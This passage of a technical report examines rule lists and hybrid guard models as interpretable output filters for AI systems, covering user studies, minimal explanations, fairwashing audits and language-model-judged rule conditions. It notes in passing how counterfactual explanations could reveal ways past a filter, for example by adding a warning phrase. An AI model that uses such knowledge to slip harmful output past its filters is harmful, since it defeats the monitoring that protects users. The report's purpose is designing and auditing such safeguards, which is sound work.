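A company can combine a rule list with a black box in a hybrid model, where a readable component decides some inputs and the black box decides the rest. The simplest way to build one from a rule list is to change the default rule from "otherwise, allow" to "otherwise, ask the guard model". In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) define a hybrid model's transparency as the share of inputs that the readable component decides. They accept Rudin's criticism that researchers have talked about the trade-off without measuring it, and they propose to measure it by plotting accuracy against transparency.

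The effect on accuracy depends only on the inputs that the list takes over. If the list decides a share *t* of the inputs and makes mistakes on a share *a* of them, while the black box would have made mistakes on a share *b* of the same inputs, then

error of the hybrid = error of the black box alone + *t*(*a* − *b*).

If the list decides 40% of the inputs and misclassifies 3% of them, where the black box would have misclassified 2%, the total error rises by 0.4 percentage points. The hybrid loses no accuracy if the list is as accurate as the black box on the inputs it decides. A sensible list takes the easy inputs first, so accuracy should stay about level at low transparency and fall once the list has to decide harder cases. Ferry and colleagues report that their partly transparent hybrids performed as well as a black box alone, and sometimes better.

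A hybrid can do better because a simple component has less freedom to fit chance patterns. Ferry and colleagues illustrate this with a board of 36 small squares, each of which a model colours in one of two ways, so there are 2<sup>36</sup> possible models. If a simpler model colours the middle 16 squares in four blocks of four, there are only 20 single squares and four blocks to colour, which reduces the number of possible models to 2<sup>24</sup>. About 560 examples are enough for the first class and about 390 for the second, according to the formula Rivest used, with an error of at most 5% and a 5% chance of failure. The simpler model saves examples only if the squares within each block should have the same colour, because otherwise it cannot fit the data.

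Ferry and colleagues derive a more detailed guarantee, which is strongest when both components receive some of the inputs. The best share for the readable component shrinks as the black box gets more complex, because a complex model needs more training examples. The share grows with the total amount of data, because the black box can then learn enough from a smaller part of it. Ferry and colleagues warn against using the formula to choose the share in practice, because it assumes that some hybrid makes no mistakes and its limits are loose. A company therefore has to find the best share by experiment.

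The program HybridCORELS lets the user set the transparency and proves that its rule list is optimal for the chosen objective. Earlier programs relied on random local searches, which made it hard to reach a chosen level of transparency reliably. HybridCORELS can start with a trained black box and find a rule list to classify some of the examples in its place. It can also learn the list first, then train the black box with extra weight on the examples the list doesn't classify. A company that buys a trained guard model can use only the first method, unless it can train the model further.

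For an output filter, the easy inputs are mostly harmless ones. Suppose that a guard model with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 900 and raises 9,990 false alarms. Suppose that a rule list is then added in front of it and allows half of the outputs, including 20 harmful ones. If the guard model's rates stay the same on the other half, it catches 882 harmful outputs, 18 fewer than before, and raises 4,990 false alarms, 5,000 fewer. Precision rises from 8% to 15%.

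That estimate is probably too favourable. Guard models raise many of their false alarms on harmless text that sounds dangerous, and a careful company would not write a rule that lets such text through unread. If only 500 of the false alarms came from outputs that the list allows, the company would avoid 28 false alarms for each additional miss, which is too few to justify a miss that could contain instructions for a weapon.

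This hybrid has a transparency of 50%, although the guard model makes every decision to block. With harm this rare, a list could decide 99% of the traffic without explaining any refusals. To make refusals readable too, the company has to add rules that block clear cases of harm. It should then report both the overall transparency and the share of blocked outputs that these rules account for.

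## Whether people can follow a rule list: studies and proofs since 2016

A company that gives up some accuracy to use a rule list does so because people can read the list. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) complain that most earlier work simply called any model made of rules interpretable. They argue that the order of the rules makes a list hard to understand, and they tested this on students.

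### What the fifth rule requires

The example rule list was learned from medical records and assigns a disease to each patient. Its values for body mass index and doctor visits are on the dataset's own scale.

1. If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is 50 or older: lung cancer.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is at risk of depression: depression.
3. Otherwise, if body mass index is at least 0.2 and the patient is 60 or older: diabetes.
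4. Otherwise, if the patient has headaches and dizziness: depression.
5. Otherwise, if doctor visits are at least 0.3: diabetes.
6. Otherwise, if the patient tends to be tired: depression.
7. Otherwise: diabetes.

Rule 5 looks like a simple statement about people who often see a doctor. But it applies only when rules 1 to 4 have all failed, so its full condition is:

doctor visits of at least 0.3, **and not** (respiratory illness and smoker and 50 or older), **and not** at risk of depression, **and not** (body mass index of at least 0.2 and 60 or older), **and not** (headaches and dizziness).

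That is nine tests instead of one. The negated groups are the hardest because each can fail in several ways. Replacing rule 5 with rules that stand alone and join their tests only with "and" would take ten rules.

A reader needs all nine tests to work out which patients rule 5 captures, but can ignore rule 3 when working out whether a frequent visitor gets the label "diabetes", because that rule also gives the label "diabetes". The objection therefore applies mainly to lists with exceptions, like the household list, and much less to RIPPER's two-label lists.

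Lakkaraju and colleagues measure a rule's length by adding the tests of all earlier rules to its own. By this measure, the 11 rules of a Bayesian Rule List for the medical data averaged 8.46 tests, while the 12 rules of their own unordered model averaged 3.17. If the 11 rules were all about the same length, each would have only 1.4 tests as written, and the list would look longer purely because of how tests are counted. The paper also seems to apply the measure inconsistently. It reports an average of 8.60 for another list with 32 rules, but by its own definition the average for that many rules can't be below 16.5.

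*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) refines the idea by weighting each rule by the share of the data it covers:

complexity = Σ (tests to read for rule *r*) × (share of the data that *r* covers).

For a list, the number of tests again accumulates from the top. In a comparison on ten datasets, a program that produces lists often had the fewest rules but scored as more complex than programs with more rules. The score is calculated without testing any readers. It also suits output filters badly. A filter that has ten blocking rules with two tests each and allows 99% of outputs by default would score close to 20, almost entirely because of the allowed outputs, which nobody asks about. The paper also defines a separate score for each label, which a company could use to look only at blocked outputs.

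### The study with 47 students

Lakkaraju and colleagues instead propose rule sets, which they call decision sets. Their program searches for an accurate set with few, short rules that overlap little. If no rule matches an input, the set gives a default label. If several match, a tie-breaking function chooses among them.

The researchers recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford, all familiar with if-then logic. Each student saw either a decision set or a Bayesian Rule List, both learned from the medical data, and answered twelve questions. Ten were true-or-false questions about incomplete descriptions, such as whether one can be certain that a smoker with a respiratory illness has lung cancer. For the other two, students wrote a short paragraph describing all the characteristics of patients with a certain disease. Two evaluators marked the paragraphs independently, and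 the researchers excluded any paragraph on which the evaluators disagreed.

| | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions of a disease | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Students who saw the list often forgot that a rule applies only when no earlier rule does. Some described one disease in terms of another, writing for example that a patient without a diagnosis of lung cancer is likely to have depression. The order objection predicts these mistakes. The 17% figure is particularly worrying for audits, because an auditor who asks "What does this filter block?" has the same task as the students who described a disease.

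The times and word counts for descriptions are less reliable because they cover only correct answers. If half of the students saw the list, 17% comes to about eight descriptions.

The study also does not isolate the effect of order, because the two models had different rules. A different program learned each model, and the list had no rules for two rare blood cancers. A cleaner test would give one group an ordered list and the other an unordered set that produces the same verdicts.

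The tasks also favoured rule sets. No question gave students a complete patient record and asked for the label, which is easy to find with a list. Reviewers do this task when they check why a filter blocked an output. Rule sets might have a much smaller advantage there, and lists might even do better when the rules in a set conflict.

### What order is good for

Conflicts between rules are the main weakness of rule sets. In the decision set that Lakkaraju and colleagues print next to the list, a 62-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a body mass index of 0.3 matches one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes. Their tie-breaking function picks the rule with the higher F1 score on the training data, but a reader cannot tell from the rules which one that is. Across their datasets, 14% to 22% of cases needed the tie-breaking function or the default label.

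Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, point out that *Interpretable Decision Sets* measures overlap between rules only on cases in the dataset, so two rules may conflict for the first time on a new input. A rule list with a default rule gives every possible input exactly one label, but they know of no method that guarantees this for a learned rule set.

Order can also make a classifier shorter. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, give an example with eight items that have features such as A, B and C. They measure size by counting every test and every label. The smallest list that labels all eight items correctly has size 7, and the smallest rule set has size 11. This is the list, next to a rule set of that size:

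| Rule list | Rule set |
|---|---|
| If A: yes | If A: yes |
| Otherwise, if B: no | If C and not B: yes |
| Otherwise, if C: yes | If B and not A: no |
| Otherwise: no | If neither A nor C: no |

The set is longer because it has to repeat the exceptions, as in the household example. But Yu and colleagues concede that a set explains a single verdict most simply, because any rule that fires is a complete explanation. For an item with none of the three features, the set's last rule mentions only A and C. A reader of the list has to check that A, B and C are all absent, although B makes no difference here.

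A company can always cite one rule for each verdict from a rule list, even if that rule is only part of the explanation. If it uses a rule set instead, it may have to cite several rules and the method for choosing among them.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, learn a set of rules in natural language and argue that people can edit each rule "without re-validating the rest". But their method ranks the labels, and when several rules fire, it assigns the highest-ranked label. Sorting the rules by the rank of their labels would therefore produce a rule list with the same verdicts. A new rule for a high-ranking label can override verdicts that were correct before, so a careful company would still have to check the other rules.

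A ranking of labels is still easier to remember than the order of twenty rules. A filter could apply its "block" rules, then its "review" rules, then its "allow" rules, with the rules for each label in any order. But like RIPPER's lists, it could not put an "allow" exception before the "block" rules.

### Studies of length and transparency

Other experiments have tested size, format and transparency, but most did not test order. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and two kinds of rules, and found that people answered questions most accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables. A company could print a short rule list for its reviewers as a table, with combinations of conditions side by side. The study did not compare ordered with unordered rules.

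*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) presents a model with unordered rules in which one test can accept several values of a feature. In its usability study, people answered more accurately and faster with this model than with competing rule-based models. The study compared whole models, so it cannot show how much of the difference was due to the rules being unordered.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) collected about 3,000 judgements from online workers on how plausible they found individual rules. The workers had no strong preference for short rules, and in some subject areas they slightly preferred longer ones. An extra test may make a rule sound better supported even if it adds nothing. The study did not cover rule lists, and people can find a rule plausible but still make mistakes when applying it.

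Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of transparency in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices using a model that added up weighted features. Some could see the features and weights, while others saw only the prediction. People who saw a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But those who could see the features and weights were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

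That result should concern anyone who plans to show reviewers the rule behind each verdict. Reviewers may check whether the rule matches and forget to ask whether the output is harmful. The experiments used weighted sums, so it is unclear whether a single matched rule would distract people as much. A company could test this by having some reviewers judge the output before they see the rule.

### The matched rule and a sufficient reason

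A person can follow a list to its verdict and still misunderstand why the verdict came out that way. Suppose that a filter uses this list:

1. If the output contains a warning phrase, allow it.
2. If it names a dangerous pair and contains the word "add", block it.
3. If it names a dangerous pair, block it.
4. Otherwise, allow it.

Rule 2 captures "For a stubborn stain, add some ammonia to the bleach." Meeting its condition does not guarantee a block, because the filter would allow the same text if it included a warning phrase. The condition also tests for the word "add", which makes no difference here because rule 3 would block the output without that word. If an operator deletes rule 2 to release the output, the filter will still block it.

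What guarantees the verdict is that the output names a dangerous pair and contains no warning phrase. With these two facts fixed, every output gets blocked. If either fact changes, the filter allows this output. Such a combination is a minimal sufficient reason, or "abductive explanation" in the technical papers. Marques-Silva (2026) gives the formal definition. If *κ*(*v*) is the label of input *v*, a set of features *X* is sufficient when

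*κ*(*x*) = *κ*(*v*) for every input *x* that has the same values as *v* on all features in *X*.

A reason is minimal if no feature can be left out of it. The definition covers all combinations of feature values, including those that never occur in real text, so a minimal reason can include a feature that makes no practical difference.

The opposite question is what would have to change for the filter to allow the output. Here, either removing the dangerous pair or adding a warning phrase would be enough. An auditor can learn from the second answer that rule 1 has a flaw, but a user can learn from it how to get past the filter, so a company should be careful about giving such explanations to the public.

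Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe how to find a sufficient reason by hand. A person starts with the tests of the matched rule, then adds the first failed test from each earlier rule with a different label. For the ammonia output, this gives "dangerous pair", "add" and "no warning phrase". The result is always sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary tests, such as "add" here.

They applied this method to lists learned by CN2 and measured what share of the tests was unnecessary. On many datasets, at least some cases had no unnecessary tests. On the worst dataset, about half of the tests were unnecessary on average, and for individual cases the share could reach 80% or more. Explanations read off decision trees also contained unnecessary tests, with an average share of about 60% or higher on the worst datasets.

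They conclude from such results that people cannot rely on reading a list to find explanations that are both correct and minimal. That follows from their definition, but the standard is demanding. If a reviewer gets three tests when two would do, the explanation is still correct. Reading the matched rule without the added tests is a bigger problem, because the reviewer can wrongly infer that a condition guarantees a verdict.

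One of their own examples shows how easy it is to misread a list. The list has seven rules and six yes-or-no features, and they write that the default rule decides the input whose features are all false. But rule 5 matches that input, because it requires only that features 1 and 3 be false. They also first give the input's label as 0, then explain why it is 1.

### Why a minimal reason is hard to compute

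A program can find a minimal reason by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time. Each time, it checks whether any input with the remaining values would get a different label. If so, it puts the feature back.

This check is quick for a decision tree because each endpoint's condition joins tests with "and". The program only has to look for an endpoint with another label that is compatible with the remaining values. For a rule list, the program has to look for an input that matches a rule with another label and fails every earlier rule. An earlier rule with three tests can fail in three ways, and making one rule fail may make another match.

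Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, proved that finding even one minimal reason is NP-hard for rule lists. For trees, a program can do it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. One way to see the difficulty is to translate a well-known hard problem into a list. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values for yes-or-no variables satisfies a series of requirements such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". For each requirement, write a rule that blocks inputs that violate it:

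if not *a*, and not *b*, and *c*: block.

The list ends with "otherwise, allow", a rule that an input reaches only if it satisfies every requirement. If no such input exists, the list blocks everything, and the minimal reason for any verdict is the empty set because no feature matters. If one exists, the minimal reason for a blocked input contains at least one feature. A program that could quickly find minimal reasons for every list could therefore also quickly solve the original problem, and no known method does that in all cases.

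The construction needs three tests per rule. If every condition has at most two yes-or-no tests, checking each rule becomes a version of the problem that programs can always solve quickly. A company can therefore avoid the difficulty by keeping conditions this short, though it may then need more rules.

Longer conditions are also manageable in practice. In Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's experiments, a program using modern solvers took only a small fraction of a second per case. The proof is a stronger argument against expecting people to find minimal reasons by eye than against using rule lists. A filter could compute the reason automatically and show it next to the matched rule. But if a trained model decides whether the conditions hold, the computed reason covers only the rules.

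### When a rule list describes another model

These results all concern rule lists that make the decisions themselves. If a list only approximates a black box, people may follow the list perfectly and still be wrong about the system.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a dishonest company could answer complaints about an unfair model with a rule list that imitates the model but looks fairer. They measure unfairness as the difference between the shares of two groups that receive the favourable label. If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 17% of women, its unfairness is 0.13.

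Their program, LaundryML, changes the objective of CORELS to

(1 − *β*) × disagreement with the black box + *β* × unfairness + *λK*,

where *λK* is the usual penalty for length. A higher *β* puts more weight on looking fair. The program produces many good lists instead of one, so the company can choose the most convenient. A list that gives everyone the same label has an unfairness of zero, so looking fair is easy. The difficult part is to keep the fidelity high as well.

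The researchers trained random forests on two datasets and produced 50 lists for each of 12 settings. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest, they chose the one with the highest fidelity:

| Task | Unfairness of the forest | Unfairness of the list | Fidelity of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income above $50,000 (men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Predicting reoffending (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

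The income list is a more convincing deception than the reoffending list. A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the forest but the least important in the income list. The reoffending list gives a different prediction from the forest for one person in four, which an auditor who could see the forest's predictions would easily notice. Fidelity also tended to be slightly lower for people outside the complaining group, so an auditor could test a suspicious explanation on new cases.

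Individuals have less chance of noticing the deception. In a second experiment, Aïvodji and colleagues fitted a separate list for each person who had received an unfavourable prediction, using cases similar to that person's. With the highest *β*, they found lists for 2,634 women in the income data. Each woman's list gave her the same label as the forest and had zero unfairness among her similar cases. Her explanation would agree with her own result, so she could not detect the deception by comparing the two.

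The same trick could work with an output filter. If a company's guard model flags harmless text in a certain dialect unusually often, the company could hide this by fitting a list that matches most of the guard's verdicts on clearly harmful text but has no rule that affects the dialect. High overall fidelity would mean little, because if the guard flags 1% of outputs, a list that allows everything has a fidelity of 99%. An auditor should ask for fidelity on flagged outputs, separately for each group of users.

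If the company claims that the list makes the decisions, an auditor can check by running stored outputs through the list and comparing the results with the logged verdicts. Any mismatch means that something other than the list decided that output.

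## Conditions that a language model judges or writes

A rule list is easy to rerun on stored outputs when every condition is a fixed test, such as whether an output contains the words "never mix". But Gémes and colleagues' rules over words and grammar missed more than half of the offensive posts in each of their three test sets. Many recent systems therefore write a condition as a question for a language model to answer, such as "Does this text threaten a person?". Others have a language model write the conditions as program code, which then runs without the model.

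### From word patterns to questions

*Rule By Example* (2023) falls between the two older approaches, word rules and neural classifiers. It pairs each logical rule about hateful text with example texts. A neural network learns to recognise texts that resemble a rule's examples, so a rule can apply to a text that shares none of its wording. A reader can see which rule and examples a text resembled, but not which features made the network score them as similar.

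A language model can judge a condition written as an ordinary sentence. The first rule of the household list allowed any output containing "never mix", even if the output went on to explain how to mix the products outdoors. The question "Does this text only warn against mixing these products?" describes the exception much better than a list of phrases does. It is a learned condition because a trained model answers the question.

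Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, split the detection of hate speech into ten such questions, which they drew from the definitions of international organisations and social media platforms:

| | Question, in short |
|---|---|
| Q1 | Does the text target anyone because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion? |
| Q2 | Does it insult them because of that characteristic? |
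| Q3 | Does it use slurs, epithets or negative stereotypes about a group? |
| Q4 | Does it dehumanise a group or demonise it as a threat? |
| Q5 | Does it blame a group for society's problems? |
| Q6 | Does it call for excluding a group or denying it equal rights? |
| Q7 | Does it threaten a group or wish it harm? |
| Q8 | Does it call on others to attack a group? |
| Q9 | Does the speaker seriously endorse the message, rather than quote, report or joke? |
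| Q10 | Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked? |

The model answers each of the ten questions in a separate call that includes a short explanation of the question and some worked examples. A small decision tree learned from labelled texts, rather than the model, then uses the answers to classify the text as hate speech or not.

Ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, so an auditor could check this part of the classifier completely by printing the tree's result for each one. A company could also give the answers to CORELS, which would search for the best rule list over them. Girón and colleagues used a standard greedy tree learner with almost no tuning and required each endpoint of the tree to hold at least 1% of the training data by weight. Like the minimum share in Bayesian Rule Lists, this limit would prevent rare harm from having its own endpoint unless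 the company gave harmful outputs extra weight.

### One branch as a rule list

Girón and colleagues print the paths that five texts took through one of their trees. Four of these paths begin with "yes" to Q3. Two of the four are identical, so they translate into three rules:

1. If the text uses slurs or stereotypes and threatens or wishes harm, but the speaker does not endorse it: not hate speech.
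2. Otherwise, if it uses slurs or stereotypes, the speaker endorses it, and it dehumanises a group without threatening or blaming it: hate speech.
3. Otherwise, if it uses slurs or stereotypes, the speaker endorses it, and it dehumanises a group, blames it and calls for its exclusion, without threatening it: hate speech.

Each rule repeats the whole path through the tree, so no text can match two rules and their order makes no difference. The tree gives a probability of 60% for rule 2 and 57% for rule 3, although a text needs two more signs of hate to match rule 3. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but translating the tree into rules lets a reader notice and question it.

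Someone who writes the list by hand can use the order to make it shorter:

1. If the speaker does not endorse the message: allow.
2. Otherwise, if the text threatens a group or wishes it harm: block.
3. Otherwise, if it dehumanises a group: block.
4. Otherwise, allow.

Girón and colleagues chose a learned tree over fixed rules like these because datasets use different definitions of hate speech, and a learned tree can adapt to each. That is a good reason when the goal is to match a dataset's labels. But a company with a written policy already has its definition, and a tree learned from labels may copy the ways reviewers departed from it.

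Stopping at the first match could also save computing time. Answering all ten questions took 1.2 seconds per text with a model of 24 billion parameters, so a million outputs would take one graphics processor about two weeks. The five printed paths used three to six answers each. However, a harmless output reaches the default rule only after every blocking condition has failed, so a list saves little time on ordinary traffic unless an early rule allows most of it. If that rule allows a harmful output by mistake, the later questions are never applied to it.

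### Results within and across datasets

Girón and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They compared the checklist with asking the same model directly whether a text is hate speech, and with training the model further on labelled texts.

The checklist beat the direct question on nearly every dataset and model. On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, the 24-billion-parameter model scored 0.625 with the direct question and 0.802 with the checklist. Splitting up the question may explain only part of this gain, because the checklist prompts also included explanations and examples that the direct prompt lacked, and the tree was trained on labelled texts from other datasets.

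The comparison with further training is closer. These are the results for the same model:

| Training data | Classifier | AUC on the same dataset | Average AUC on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Checklist | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| | Further training | 0.912 | 0.910 |
| HateXplain | Checklist | 0.830 | 0.901 |
| | Further training | 0.924 | 0.658 |
| Stormfront | Checklist | 0.934 | 0.863 |
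| | Further training | 0.934 | 0.809 |

Across eight models and three training sets, further training gave a higher average than the checklist on the other datasets in 16 of 24 comparisons. The checklist compared best with one model, for which it still worked on other datasets. Training on HateXplain can make a model learn patterns specific to that dataset and then fail on others.

The paper's claim that the checklist is more robust rests mainly on a ratio, the AUC on a new dataset divided by the AUC on the original one. A classifier can get a high ratio by doing badly on the original dataset. With the smallest model, trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the average ratio was 108% for the checklist and 99% for further training, but their average AUCs on the other datasets were 0.684 and 0.851. The highest average ratio in the paper, 194%, came from a model that did much worse than guessing on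 every dataset.

AUC also doesn't show recall at a very low false positive rate, which is the most important number for an output filter. These tests used only posts and test sentences about hate, not chatbot answers.

### A coding model inside an old rule learner

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, in which a language model writes each condition as a short Python function during training. The finished classifier runs without the language model. An auditor can read exactly what each condition tests, and the same text always gets the same answer.

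The procedure around the model comes from SLIPPER, the 1999 successor to RIPPER that adds up weighted rules. Every training example starts with the same weight. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It draws up to 100 examples, favouring those with high weights, and asks the model for one rule that covers mostly positive examples.
2. It runs the rule on all the training data and adds up the weight of the positive examples it covers (*p*) and of the negative ones (*q*).
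3. If the rule is good enough, it keeps the rule with a weight of *α* = ½ ln((*p* + *ε*)/(*q* + *ε*)), where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If not, it adjusts the weight of the default rule.
4. It multiplies the weight of each covered positive example by *e*<sup>−*α*</sup> and of each covered negative one by *e*<sup>*α*</sup>, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose a rule covers harmful outputs with 8% of the total weight and harmless ones with 2%. Then *α* is ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. The program halves the weight of the covered harmful outputs and doubles that of the covered harmless ones, so both groups now have the same weight. The model then has to find a new rule, because proposing the same one again would gain nothing. The resulting classifier is a scorecard: to classify an output, the program adds the weights of all matching rules to the negative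 weight of the default rule and checks whether the sum is positive.

Kumar and colleagues compared the language model with SLIPPER's own search, which builds a rule by testing one attribute after another, on tables of data about subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. When both were limited to 100 examples per round, the language model's rules were better at all nine training sizes. With 1,200 training examples, the average error was 22.5% for the language model's rules and 23.4% for SLIPPER's. When SLIPPER could search all the data, as it normally can, it overtook the basic version of CLIPPER at about 500 examples. Kumar and colleagues closed most of this gap by adding a table of the best single test for each attribute to the prompt. With these hints, CLIPPER had the lower error at every size except 2,000, the largest.

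Another experiment tested whether the weights are necessary. In some versions, one matching rule was enough for a positive label, and the program removed the covered examples after each round, as RIPPER does. Those versions are rule lists in which every rule before the default gives the same label. In this experiment, the language model could check how many positive and negative examples in the full data a draft rule covered. The table shows the average error on seven datasets.

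| Who writes the rules, and how they combine | 100 examples | 600 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, weighted sum | 24.8% | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| Language model, any rule is enough | 24.4% | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| Language model, whole classifier in one step | 25.4% | 24.1% | 24.2% |
| SLIPPER's search, weighted sum | 26.2% | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| SLIPPER's search, any rule is enough | 26.7% | 23.4% | 22.6% |

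The plain list was about as accurate as the scorecard when the rules came from the language model. Asking the model for the whole classifier at once worked less well, and more data hardly helped.

The model's advantage seems to come from knowing what the columns mean. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names in the tables with meaningless codes, the average error with 250 examples rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The same knowledge could bring prejudices into a rule about reoffending, though a reader could at least see them in its code.

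The gains were larger on text. On five collections of spam and reviews, with 750 training examples, CLIPPER had an average error of 14.8%, SLIPPER 26.0%, and the best of the other learners, a decision tree, 21.3%. CLIPPER could use regular expressions, which are patterns such as "a number followed by 'mg'", while SLIPPER could only test for single words. CLIPPER's average error was still only 16.4% when it was restricted to single words. But nearly half of its lead over SLIPPER comes from YouTube comments, where SLIPPER did unusually badly and the decision tree did better than both.

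These collections have long been public, so the language model may have seen them during training. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a set of economics abstracts whose labels were published after the model's training data ended. On this set, with 750 examples, CLIPPER's error was 6.9% and SLIPPER's was 8.4%. With single words only, CLIPPER did slightly worse than SLIPPER, with an error of 9.0%. So CLIPPER's advantage on new text may be much smaller than the main result suggests.

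Tasks with many labels remained difficult. In a task with 55 medical calculators to choose from for each patient note, CLIPPER chose the right one in at most 28.5% of cases, and SLIPPER in 30.9%.

### Rules in plain language

Zhou and colleagues have one language model write rules and another apply them. These are the unordered rules with ranked labels described earlier. If a rule fires on the wrong text, the first model adds an exception to that rule. If no rule fires and the default label is wrong, it writes a new rule.

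The program stores the model's answer for each rule on each validation text, so it can evaluate any combination of rules without asking the model again. For 50 candidate rules and 1,000 texts, it needs 50,000 answers, which are enough to evaluate all of the roughly 10 billion ways to choose ten rules. A company could also use stored answers to test every order of a short rule list.

On three tasks with long documents, the learned rules raised a large model's macro-F1 from 0.743 to 0.790 for contracts, from 0.789 to 0.795 for peer reviews and from 0.517 to 0.597 for hospital readmissions. A small model trained only on the labels scored higher on all three, with 0.847, 0.825 and 0.630. When a model with 4 billion parameters wrote and applied the rules, the rules lowered its score on two of the three tasks, so a company may not be able to save money by using a model that small as the judge.

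The best overall system in the paper classifies text without reading the rules. Zhou and colleagues train a small model on explanations that a large model wrote using the rules, then improve the small model by trial and error. They describe the rules as a global explanation of the small model. In this report's terms, the rules are a surrogate for that model, and an auditor would need to know their fidelity to it.

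*Narrative Learning* (2025) uses a passage of plain-language instructions as its classifier instead of a list of separate rules. A language model applies the passage and revises it in response to mistakes. People can read such a passage easily, but unlike with a rule list, a program cannot check which sentence produced a verdict.

### Weighted sums, ordered rules and prompts

Once a model has judged the conditions, something has to combine the answers. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, tested whether the language model should do this too. Their system learns up to ten rules in plain language. For each text *x*, the model judges whether rule *j* points to the positive label (*z<sub>j</sub>* = 1), points to the negative label (−1) or does not apply (0). A logistic regression then adds up the answers:

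probability of the positive label = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>), where *s* = *b* + Σ *β<sub>j</sub> z<sub>j</sub>*.

The program learns the weights *β<sub>j</sub>* and the constant *b* from labelled texts, and it can set the weight of a useless rule to zero. Yang and colleagues compared this scorecard with three prompts that gave the language model the same rules and asked for a verdict. The averages below are over their six tasks, which include detecting fake reviews and text written by AI:

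| Who combines the rules | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.5% |
| Language model, given the rules | 70.8% |
| Language model, given the rules and their weights | 68.6% |
| Language model, given the rules, the weights and the weighted sum's verdict | 71.7% |

Telling the model the weights made it less accurate on average. Even when given the weighted sum's verdict, it did worse on five of the six tasks than if it had simply repeated that verdict. A company that pastes its policy into a prompt and asks for a decision also relies on the model to combine the rules. These results favour asking the model about each rule separately and letting a program combine the answers. The main comparison did not include an ordered list, so the results do not show that a weighted sum works better than one.

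Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a larger scorecard for deciding whether a chatbot should answer a prompt. A language model lists who could be affected by a helpful answer, which harmful or beneficial actions could follow, and what effects each action could have. It also rates how likely, how serious and how immediate each effect is. The harmfulness score is a sum over all these effects:

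score = Σ *γ* × *W*<sub>action</sub> × *W*<sub>likelihood</sub> × *W*<sub>extent</sub> × *W*<sub>immediacy</sub>,

where *γ* stands for discounts on benefits and on delayed effects. There are 28 adjustable numbers in total, 16 of them for types of harmful action.

Anyone can read the weights and question them. Li and colleagues fitted them to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and defamation received the highest weight, above harm to children. A company that disagrees with this ranking can change the weights without retraining the language model. A benefit counted for 7.59% as much as a comparable harm, so about 13 benefits were needed to offset one harm.

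A reader can examine all 28 weights and still struggle to explain a single score, because it is a sum with hundreds of terms. The large models that produced the training data generated 18.5 million features for about 19,000 prompts, or nearly 1,000 per prompt. The score may also depend on how thoroughly the model lists harms, because each additional harm raises the total.

SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 score of 0.81 on public tests of prompts, while the existing systems scored below 0.72. Because the comparison was between whole systems, it does not show how much the weighted sum contributed or whether an ordered list over the same effects would have done as well.

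CLIPPER's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of combining rules differently, since it changed little besides how the program learned and combined them. But all the rules in its lists gave the same label. None of these comparisons tests a list that puts exceptions first, where the order of the rules matters.

### Setting the threshold on a judged score

A model assigns a probability to each possible next word before it writes one, so "yes" and "no" each have a probability. When a model refuses to answer or ignores the required format, Girón and colleagues take whichever of the two is more probable. In a safety filter, it might be better to send the text to a person, since a refusal can itself be a sign that the text is dangerous.

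A company can also use the score for every output and treat a condition as true only when its score is above a threshold. Language models are often overconfident, so a score of 95% may mean more than a 5% chance of error. The company can set the threshold with risk control, a method that uses labelled examples to keep a chosen error rate below a limit. Schirmer and colleagues use it for their online monitor.

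The simplest version works by ranking. Suppose a company wants to miss at most 5% of harmful outputs and has scores for 199 harmful examples. It sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score and flags everything at or above it. If a new harmful output comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among all 200 scores, old and new. The filter misses it only if it ranks among the lowest ten, which happens with probability 10/200, or 5%.

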